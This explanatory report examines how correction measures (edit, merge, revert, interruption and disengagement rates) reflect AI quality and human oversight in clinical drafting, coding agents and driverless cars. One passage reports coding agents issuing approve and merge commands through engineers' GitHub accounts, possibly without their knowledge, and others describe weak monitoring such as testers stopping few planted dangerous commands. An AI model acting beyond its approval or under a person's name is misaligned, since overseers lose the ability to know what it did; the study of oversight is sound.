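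Differences between people are a particular problem in a staged rollout, because the first users are often volunteers. Suppose that, given similar suggestions, enthusiasts accept 40% and sceptics accept 15%. If enthusiasts receive 80% of the suggestions in the pilot, the overall acceptance rate is 35%. If they receive only 30% in the general release, the rate drops to 22.5%, even though the tool and everyone's habits are the same.

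### How much a person changed a draft

People can accept or ignore a short code suggestion almost at once. They more often keep part of a drafted email or report and change the rest, so organisations also measure how much they changed. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the draft into the version used.

Long drafts give people more to change, so machine translation researchers divide the number of word edits by the number of words in the corrected version. They call the result the translation edit rate, and they count moving a phrase as one edit.

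| Version sent | Word edits | Words | Translation edit rate | Change to the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take 5 mg once daily with food." | 1 | 7 | 14% | Cut to a tenth |
| "Please have your 50 mg each day during a meal." | 8 | 10 | 80% | None |

Suppose a doctor deletes one character from a drafted message and prevents a tenfold overdose. In another draft, the doctor rewrites a sentence to sound friendlier and leaves the instruction as it was. The size of an edit shows how much text changed, which has little to do with how serious the error was. In a 100-word message, the dose correction changes one word, so the edit rate is 1%. A team that counted every draft with an edit rate below 10% as "accepted with minor changes" would include the draft with the overdose.

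Cuts, by contrast, can make the edit rate overstate the errors in a draft. If a doctor trims a 60-word draft to its 20 most useful words, the 40 deletions divided by the 20 remaining words give an edit rate of 200%, although the draft may have contained no errors.

Real edits often mix the two kinds of change. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) shows a draft from a Dutch hospital next to the reply that the clinician sent. The patient had been ill with norovirus and needed to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus can remain in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, and advised waiting until then. The clinician's reply was about twice as long: it opened with sympathy, mentioned possible further tests, closed with good wishes, and told the patient to wait four weeks. Most of the edit distance comes from the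 added text, while the new waiting time, which changes what the patient should do, accounts for a word or two.

Somebody has to read the edits and sort them by type to separate such changes. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Editing with AI*, a study of nine eye doctors in India who answered common questions about cataract surgery. In the answers the doctors changed, the researchers counted 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and 9 rewordings. Corrections of content were about a fifth of the changes. Some of these corrections were small but important. One draft told patients that surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during the operation, and a doctor changed only the first sentence to say that some steps do use needles.

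The editing tool also affected how often the doctors made changes. They edited 34 of 144 answers (24%) when they could type directly into the draft, and 51 of 144 (35%) when they had to give the AI written instructions instead. The same doctors answered the same set of questions both ways. The gap is uncertain because there were only nine doctors, but a company that redesigned its editing screen halfway through a rollout could see its edit rate shift by this much with no change in the quality of the drafts.

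### How often clinicians use drafted replies

Hospitals have tried AI drafts for patient messages on a large scale. Published usage rates vary widely, partly because studies define use differently. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit those they used.

In the Dutch hospital, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks in 2024 and chose to start from the AI draft for 58% of them. But in more than half of those, less than a tenth of the wording in the draft and the final message matched. If only replies above that threshold count as using the draft, the usage rate falls to 25%. All departments had the same prompts, yet neurologists started from the draft for 95% of replies and oncologists for 21%.

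*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals in New York for ten months and reported that they used 19.4% of drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports more than 55,000 patient messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one. If the 19.4% refers only to messages that received a reply, people used about 4% of all drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, so changes in the drafts affected the rate. Professionals preferred concise, informative drafts, though support staff cared more about empathy than physicians did.

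Acceptance and edit rates partly reflect quality. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI judge to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. Clinicians had used 132 (8%) of the drafts. The judge found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians tended to discard drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Subtler omissions, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a somewhat larger share of the errors in the drafts they used.

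That last result is tentative. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so the shift is based on a few cases, and the AI judge's error labels fully matched a physician's on only half of the 100 messages the physician checked. Still, the result fits the general pattern that reviewers catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones. If it holds, the usage rate mostly reflects the errors that clinicians can spot quickly.

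Personal preference is the other large influence. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured it in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They collected replies from three clinicians to each of 40 patient messages, then treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. An AI model compared the texts sentence by sentence to estimate how much the second clinician would have to add and delete. Starting from a colleague's reply would save only 24% of the editing, about the same as the 25–26% saved by starting from the best AI drafts.

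Some of the disagreement was over medical practice. For example, the clinicians rarely agreed on when to include backup plans for worsening symptoms, because some felt that such plans burden patients more than they help. These figures are estimates, and nobody edited a real draft. But if clinicians would rewrite most of a competent colleague's reply, then counting any edit as a correction puts the needless correction rate f close to 100%. The detection rate d can't be much higher than that, so d − f is close to zero and the edit rate provides almost no information about errors. A hospital could check this by mixing some replies written by colleagues into the drafts without labelling them. If clinicians edited those just as heavily, heavy editing of the AI's drafts would not be a sign of poor quality.

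An unedited draft is just as hard to interpret. In the eye-surgery study, one doctor would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their head, but left in a draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong". Other doctors, who didn't know how the final answers had been produced, rated those based on AI drafts as more accurate than those written from scratch, so much of the light editing was probably justified. But in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-written clinical documents, healthcare professionals said they checked an average of only 70% of the outputs line by line, and those with more trust in the tools checked less.

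Time savings were also inconsistent. In the Dutch study, the median reply took 153 seconds when clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In New York, the time taken to answer a message fell by about 7%.

Most of these usage figures come from 2023 and 2024, and newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues asked six clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital's standard records software scored 2.38 on a four-point scale of expected editing effort. Drafts from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the latest models, scored 1.46 and 1.41. Cao and colleagues didn't measure actual editing time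 or establish whether the drafts were safe. Edit rates will probably fall as hospitals switch to newer models, and hospitals will then need other evidence that clinicians are still reading drafts carefully, such as whether they catch planted errors.

### Adoption and outcomes at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of drafts that measure what happened afterwards. It reports a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba with 5,940 customer service workers, all with less than a year in the job, who answered questions about refunds, exchanges and similar problems by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. Workers could send the draft with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

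Workers sent the assistant's draft unchanged in 17.1% of chats and edited it in 4.4%, so they used it in 21.5%. Averaging each worker's daily rate instead gives 28.7%, because that method counts a quiet day as much as a busy one, and workers used the assistant less when they were handling several chats at once. The correction rate depends even more on the definition. It is 83% if both ignored and edited drafts count as corrections, but 20% if it measures only the share of used drafts that workers edited.

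On average, workers with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new powers to solve problems, since the company's rules on refunds and exchanges stayed the same. A high adoption rate in this setting could therefore accompany higher customer ratings without any increase in the number of problems solved.

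The researchers also compared each AI diagnosis with the problem category that the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Among workers with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment, adoption was 40.4% when the two matched and 37.0% when they didn't. Among those with the highest ratings, it was 19.7% and 15.5%. If a mismatch counts as an error and not using the draft counts as a correction, d − f is 3.4 percentage points for the first group and 4.2 for the second. At those values, halving the share of wrong diagnoses from 20% to 10% would raise adoption by less than half a percentage point. The recorded category is a rough test of correctness, and the worker who chose it had already seen the AI's suggestion, but adoption in this experiment differed much more between the two groups of workers than between matching and mismatched diagnoses.

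The average results also combined opposite effects on low-rated and high-rated workers. The lowest-rated fifth used the assistant in 39% of chats, and access raised their ratings by 0.81 points. The highest-rated fifth used it in 18% of chats. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, and slightly more of their customers came back with the same problem. When these workers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation, which may explain the decline.

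Alibaba gave the assistant to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. The average ratings and speeds supported that decision, but the best workers' results would have supported a more selective rollout. These workers' low adoption rate was a reason to analyze them separately, though it could not show whether the assistant would improve their work or make it worse.

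## What do merge and revert rates say about coding agents' pull requests?

A pull request is a proposal to change the code of a shared project. The author, who may be a person or an agent, posts the changes with a description, and automated tests usually run on them. Reviewers can then read the changes, comment and ask for revisions. If someone with permission merges the request, the changes become part of the project. Otherwise someone closes it unmerged, or it stays open. A later change can revert a merge by restoring the earlier code.

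People can therefore correct a coding agent before the merge, by revising or rejecting its pull request, or after it. Much of this happens in public on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, so researchers can follow an agent's work for months after someone accepts it.

### Merged, revised and rejected

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 and compared them with 567 that the same developers made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of the others.

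The researchers counted requests merged with a single commit to find out how many needed no changes. These made up 54.9% of the agent's merged requests and 58.5% of the people's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As a share of all requests, merged or not, the figures are 46% and 53%. If revisions and rejections both count as corrections, the correction rate is 54% for the agent and 47% for people.

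A pull request can receive a second commit even when no reviewer found a fault. Among the 214 agent pull requests with later commits, 48% received a bug fix, but 21% received housekeeping such as a new version number and 15% received additional features. Claude co-wrote some of the later commits in 41% of these requests, so the agent was often revising its own work. The single-commit measure also excludes fixes a developer made before opening the request.

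Rejections are even harder to interpret. Maintainers rejected 92 agent pull requests, 59 of them without explanation and 11 in favor of a different solution. Developers had opened five of the 92 only to run the automated tests. Watanabe and colleagues attributed just four of the rejections to technical shortcomings.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, found that clear agent failures accounted for more of the rejections in a larger sample, but still a minority. They read 353 rejected pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. In 35.7%, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as being duplicates or out of date. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason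 for rejection.

The reasons for rejection matter when comparing agents. In the data from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But clear failures made up 24% of Devin's rejections, against 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these figures implies that maintainers rejected about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's for clear failure. Counting every unexplained rejection as a failure too raises these rates to 25% and 24%. Excluding rejections for other reasons therefore removes most of the gap between the two agents.

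### Merged doesn't always mean approved

Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests for signs that a person had shaped the result. In 28 of them a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its code, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits directly. They found neither in 288 (79.1%), and the other 20 were unclear.

| Agent | Merged requests inspected | With reviewer feedback or commits |
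|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49 | 29 (59%) |
| Devin | 107 | 25 (23%) |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| Codex | 167 | 1 (0.6%) |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 |

As with any low correction rate, a merge with no feedback could mean that the code was good or that nobody reviewed it, and GitHub's records often don't show which. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from the same five agents. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only by AI tools, and just 16% had a recorded review by a person.

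A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, so those figures don't prove neglect. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers left a trace on 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's, so most requests there had no recorded human review, whoever wrote the code. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's requests. The rest included brief remarks like "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even a recorded human review may contain little evaluation.

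The person who submits a pull request often merges it too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found this self-merging in 77.5% of merged agent requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. Judging by account names, agents rarely approve their own code. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found that bot or agent accounts approved only 54 merged requests (0.24%), and in 33 of those a person had finished reviewing before the bot merged the request. So the person who asked the agent for the change usually also decided to accept it. That person knows what the change was for but is not an independent reviewer.

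Account names can mislead, though. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, while Codex's commits appear under the developer's name. If a developer merges work they requested from Devin, GitHub shows two accounts, but if they merge work they requested from Codex, it can look like a self-merge. Agents can also act through a person's account. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), researchers searched transcripts of agent sessions at a financial technology startup for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and confirmed by hand that agents had issued both. They note that the transcript shows who issued the command but not who decided on it. An approval on GitHub under an engineer's name could therefore come from an agent, with or without the engineer's knowledge.

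### Reverts within 90 days

A merge may reflect no review at all, so what happens to the code afterwards matters more. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Agents opened 33,596 of the requests and people opened 4,027. The human requests came from the same period as the agents' requests, December 2024 to July 2025, and from 810 projects that also had requests from agents. Kraishan capped the number of requests per project so that no single project would dominate.

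For each merged request, Kraishan found the file it had changed most and retrieved every commit to that file over the next 90 days. Kraishan counted the request as reverted if any of those commits had a message worded like a revert. The merge rates below are merged requests divided by opened requests.

| Who opened the request | Opened | Merged | Merge rate | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% | 6.1% |
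| People | 4,027 | 3,076 | 76.4% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% | 12.5% |

Compared with people's pull requests, Codex's had half the odds of being reverted and Devin's had 1.3 times the odds. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ significantly from the human rate.

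Agents with higher merge rates tended to have lower revert rates. Codex has the highest merge rate and the lowest revert rate, Cursor and Claude Code are in the middle on both, and Devin and Copilot have the lowest merge rates and the highest revert rates. Of the ten pairs of agents, eight are in the same order on both measures. The exceptions are Cursor with Claude Code and Devin with Copilot, whose revert rates are close enough for chance to explain the order. This is some evidence that merge decisions reflect the quality of the code, since the people who revert a change have often had weeks to see it working. But the evidence is weak, because with only five agents, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

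In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found that agents' pull requests that took a lot of revision before the merge were more likely to need correction afterwards. They looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem in the merged work. Within the same project, and after adjusting for the number of files, a request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix within 30 days. Difficult tasks may well cause both the revisions and the later fixes, but a team could still use a long revision history as a reason to check a change again.

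### Why the agents are hard to compare

The kind of work people gave each agent could also affect both columns of the table. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation pull requests but only 64% of their bug fixes. The merge rates of two equally capable agents could therefore differ by up to 20 points if one mostly wrote documentation and the other mostly fixed bugs. Easier tasks probably also lead to fewer reverts, which would make the two rankings agree even if reviewers paid no attention to quality.

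The tools also differ in when they open a pull request. A tool that lets its user check the code and discard bad attempts first will have a higher merge rate than one that opens a request as soon as it starts work, even if their code is equally good, because the discarded attempts never reach GitHub. Differences like this might also help explain why some tools' requests are decided faster. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot.

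Merge rates also depend on whether open requests are counted. In the dataset behind the table, 6.9% of agents' requests were still open, and the share was especially high for Copilot. Dividing by all requests counts these as unmerged, although maintainers may have merged some of them later. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) excluded open requests in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* and found merge rates of 76.8% for agents and 82.8% for people. The human rate was 91.0% in Watanabe and colleagues' study and 76.4% in the table, so human baselines differ considerably even among GitHub projects from roughly the same period.

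Kraishan's human baseline is also imperfectly matched to the agents' requests. Only 9,750 of the agents' requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones. The agents' revert rates include the other 71%, which came from projects with no human requests in the sample. If maintainers of those projects rarely revert anything, perhaps because they are careless or have few users, agents will look better than people for reasons unrelated to their code.

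The data also cannot establish whether careful review explains Codex's low revert rate, because review records covered 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, 51.2% of Copilot's and none of those written by people. A project that merges changes without reading them may also be slow to notice when they go wrong.

The method for detecting reverts misses any revert whose message uses other words, and it can count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file. The second error could be common, because a busy file collects many unrelated commits in 90 days. In the fix study, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues began with a similar rule, looking for later fixes that touched one of the same files, and found a candidate for 22.9% of merged agent requests. After human annotators and an AI judge checked whether each candidate repaired the original change, only 4.5% of the requests had a verified fix. The proportion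 may differ for reverts.

Even a genuine revert doesn't always correct an error. Nachuma and Zibran decided against using reverts as a main outcome because reverts can result from a redesign or routine maintenance.

Many of these studies draw on one public collection, AIDev, which contains agents' pull requests from GitHub. When they report similar merge rates for the same agents, they are often counting the same requests, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The human baseline may also include agent-written requests that weren't identified as such. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 requests from the human sample they used because agents or other bots had written them. At the startup in *Who Approved This?*, engineers didn't always leave a marker when they used agents, so the researchers labelled requests without one "unmarked" rather than human.

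### Newer measurements

The table's data end in July 2025, and companies have since released newer models. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, extended the period to 20 November 2025 for Python projects. They counted only closed pull requests and used a statistical model to estimate how often each agent's requests would be merged in a typical project.

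| Agent | Closed requests | Raw merge rate | Adjusted for project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

After the adjustment, Claude Code ranks above Codex, and Cursor ranks above Copilot, although neither difference is statistically significant. Codex's merge rate drops by more than 16 points, which suggests that much of its lead came from working in projects that merge most of the pull requests they receive. A company choosing an agent by raw merge rates could easily pick the one whose pull requests went to the most lenient maintainers.

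Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured bug-causing commits rather than reverts. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, using software that traces the lines changed in a bug fix back to the commit that introduced them. Agents' pull requests contained bug-causing commits about as often as people's, or somewhat less often. But in an earlier test of the software, only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually caused bugs, and it missed a third of the commits that had. Errors this large could hide a real difference between agents and people.

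### What reverts add, and what they miss

Reverts expose some of the errors that reviewers miss, which a correction rate based only on reviewers' decisions leaves out. In the error model, the correction rate was 3.9% in the case with tired reviewers and 4.3% in the case with the better agent. Per 1,000 tasks, the tired reviewers accept 961 outputs, 70 of them wrong, while the reviewers with the better agent accept about 957, 6 of them wrong. If people later find and revert 40% of the wrong outputs and never revert sound work, the revert rates are 2.9% and 0.25%, a more than tenfold difference between two cases with similar correction rates.

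This depends on people looking equally hard for errors in both cases. If the team with tired reviewers later found only 4% of its escaped errors, its revert rate would be 0.3%, and the two cases would look alike again. Reverts are most informative when someone other than the original reviewer finds the errors, such as users or a separate testing team. For a self-merged change, they may be the first independent check. However, a 90-day revert rate arrives far too late for a two-day canary release.

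People can also repair a change instead of reverting it, and they may do this more often when an agent can write the repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merged work were opened by the same agent that had done the work. Within the same projects, agents' merged requests had 1.62 times the odds of a verified fix that people's had (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). In Kraishan's data, however, the five agents had a combined revert rate of about 8%, compared with 11.5% for people. The two studies cover different projects and time windows, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But a team could conclude that agents' code needs less correction than people's if it counted only reverts, or more if it counted fixes.

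The choice of measure also changes the ranking of agents. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%. Devin had the highest revert rate and a fix rate of 3.7%. Perhaps Codex's errors were easier to repair than to undo, or its users preferred to repair them. Counting both kinds of correction would be safer for a rollout decision.

Sometimes a developer simply deletes or rewrites the code while doing other work. Pham and Ghaleb tracked functions and classes, the named building blocks of a program, and found that later commits removed 7.3% of those added by agents and 4.1% of those added by people. Half of the removals came within 3 days for agents' code and within 34 days for people's. Some of these removals are normal turnover, because agents did more work on tests and documentation, which change often. But a search for the word "revert"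 will usually miss the removals that do correct mistakes.

Code that nobody changes is as hard to interpret in pull requests as in code completions. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 files that an agent had edited and a person had later changed, in pull requests labelled as documentation work. In 41 of them the person deleted nothing, perhaps because the text was accurate or perhaps because they never read it.

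Follow-up measures cannot count faults that nobody has found. If a leap-year bug like the one in the code completion example were merged in March 2025, it might not cause a failure until 29 February 2028, and a 90-day study would count the pull request as merged and not reverted.

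## What do interruptions and takeovers say about a running agent?

People can also correct an agent while it is working. A programmer who sees Claude Code editing the wrong file can interrupt it with a new instruction or take over the task. If the mistake never reaches a pull request, it won't appear in merge and revert statistics.

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on these interruptions, counted per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

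### Approving less and interrupting more

New users of Claude Code (fewer than 50 sessions) auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

People who trust the agent more also stop it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise it differently. Suppose the agent tries to delete the wrong folder in one turn out of 20, and the user always notices. A user who approves each action will reject the command at the prompt, so the log shows a rejection and no interruption. A user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt instead. The interruption rate is 0% for the first user and 5% for the second, although the agent makes the same mistakes and both users catch all of them.

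This switch probably doesn't account for the whole increase. If it did, and if sessions in both modes had similar numbers of turns, people would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. A difference that large seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also have a better sense of when to step in, or may give the agent harder tasks.

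Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users to begin with. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report averaged about five a day. People who tried the tool and disliked it are unlikely to be in that group.

Product settings also affect the interruption rate. Now that auto mode is the default on most plans, a beginner has far fewer prompts to reject and may interrupt more often than a beginner did in 2025.

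Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption. If a person has a 1% chance of stepping in during any given minute, they will interrupt 1% of one-minute turns and 36% of 45-minute turns. An agent that moves on to longer tasks could therefore have a much higher interruption rate per turn even if the rate per minute stays the same. Reporting interruptions per hour of agent work alongside the per-turn rate would reveal this.

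People don't necessarily watch complex work more closely. Anthropic also studied other companies' agents built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Still, a low correction rate on complex tasks may partly mean that fewer people were in a position to correct anything.

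### Why people interrupt

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Had the agent made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Sometimes |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Not necessarily |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | Not necessarily |
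| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Not necessarily |
| Reasons outside the published list | 32% | Unknown |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore had a stated reason that doesn't imply fault in the agent's work. The largest group combines real corrections with information the agent may have had no way of knowing, a distinction that *SWE-chat* and *SWE-WhatIf* handle differently. If a faster, more restrained version removed every interruption in the 17% group, an interruption rate of 9% would fall to about 7.5%, even if the agent's code were no more accurate.

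In the two 7% groups, the person stops the agent and carries on without it, which is what people usually mean by a takeover. But a programmer who stops the agent because it has already found the bug, then writes the fix by hand, has probably had a good result, which a team would record as a failure if it counted every takeover as one.

These categories are approximate. Claude inferred the reasons from the session records, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand.

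The agent can also affect the interruption rate by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Asking first may prevent an interruption later, so a new version could have a lower interruption rate and still take up more of the user's time. Counting the agent's questions along with the interruptions would show whether that had happened.

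### Fewer interventions inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The two results together are better evidence of improvement than the drop in interventions alone. Staff who stopped paying attention would also intervene less, but that wouldn't explain why more of the hardest tasks succeeded. So the success rate helps distinguish a lower error rate from a lower detection rate.

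The evidence has gaps. Claude judged each task's difficulty and success. The success figure covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so the two may describe rather different work. Interventions may also have fallen because sessions got shorter. For example, if people intervened in 9% of turns throughout, a drop from 60 turns per session to 37 would reduce interventions from 5.4 to 3.3.

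The internal decline is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced users. The decline is a change over time among one company's staff, while the higher rate is a difference between users with different amounts of experience.

### Plans and single permissions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. But a plan covers a whole task, which can require many commands, while a permission prompt usually covers one command.

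If a task triggers 16 prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.97^16, or 39%. On a per-task basis, users in this example would be as critical of commands as of plans. In practice, rejections probably cluster in the tasks that go badly, so the share of tasks with a rejection would be lower than 39%.

There are other reasons to expect more objections to plans than to commands. A plan is easy to change because the agent hasn't done the work yet, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. By the time a command appears, the user may already have agreed to the overall plan. Inattention also explains part of the difference, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

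Users can also change the denominator of the rejection rate by reducing the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts and rejects 30, a rate of 3%. If a new rule removes 500 prompts for harmless commands, the same 30 rejections make up 6% of the remaining prompts, even though neither the agent nor the user's judgement has changed.

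### Takeovers in driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the longest public record of takeovers. Companies test them with a person behind the wheel who can take control, and in 2014 California began requiring reports on how often this happened. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* called this a disengagement and defined it as turning off the autonomous mode because of a detected technical failure or because safe operation required it.

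For 2019, Waymo reported an average of 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise reported 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Figures like these made it easy to rank companies. Severe crashes are too rare to compare companies quickly. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that demonstrating a difference in severe crash rates would take hundreds of millions of miles. Takeovers were much more common, and the state published them every year.

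The gap between Waymo's and Cruise's disengagement rates was too small to mean much, even if everything else had been equal. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* records that Waymo's figure came from 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles. With so few events, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 11,000 to 16,000 miles per disengagement, which easily includes Cruise's result.

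The companies also drove on different roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 2,000 miles in a city and every 50,000 miles on a freeway. A company that divides its driving equally between the two would report about 3,800 miles per disengagement. A company that used the same car but did 90% of its driving on freeways would report about 14,700. Readers could not correct for this because the public data did not record the type of road, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out. The data also did not separate tests of a finished system from tests of a new component, which would probably cause more takeovers.

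Test drivers also had different thresholds for stepping in. Apple required its drivers to take control whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, according to The Loop's *Apple’s self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design* (2019). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, said its drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

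A company with cautious drivers can therefore look worse than one with a less capable car:

| Per million miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the car | 50 | 80 |
| Mistakes the driver stops | 50 | 70 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 150 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Mistakes nobody stops | 0 | 10 |

In this invented example, Company B does 2.5 times as well on the published measure, although its car makes more mistakes and its drivers miss some of them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends also looking at miles per collision, because cautious drivers can shorten the distance between takeovers while lengthening the distance between crashes.

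In some disengagements, the car's software detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calls these passive disengagements. Better fault detection could make them more frequent, even though the car would be safer.

As with coding agents, many takeovers have causes other than a system failure. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* identifies 35 factors behind takeovers, based on interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Seven concerned the system's inability to handle its surroundings. Others included the driver's state and perception of other people.

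A low takeover rate can also mean that nobody is watching. Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars and filmed them. Press accounts quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026) describe employees climbing into the back seat and test drivers falling asleep. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said people struggled to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". Google abandoned the feature that prompted drivers to take over.

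### The incentive not to intervene

Publishing the rate gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers. Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog about the safety of autonomous vehicles, describes a hypothetical test car that is about to run a red light late at night. The driver has been told to keep the number of takeovers low, sees no traffic, and lets the car run the light. The car has made a serious mistake, but the company's disengagement record looks better than if the driver had done the job properly and taken over.

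Easy driving also made the numbers look better. A company could collect thousands of uneventful miles by driving around an empty block at four in the morning. One that had just started testing in rain would probably see more takeovers, even if its technology was improving. The blog claims that competition for funding and publicity would push borderline decisions toward better-looking results, but it doesn't claim that companies deliberately manipulated them.

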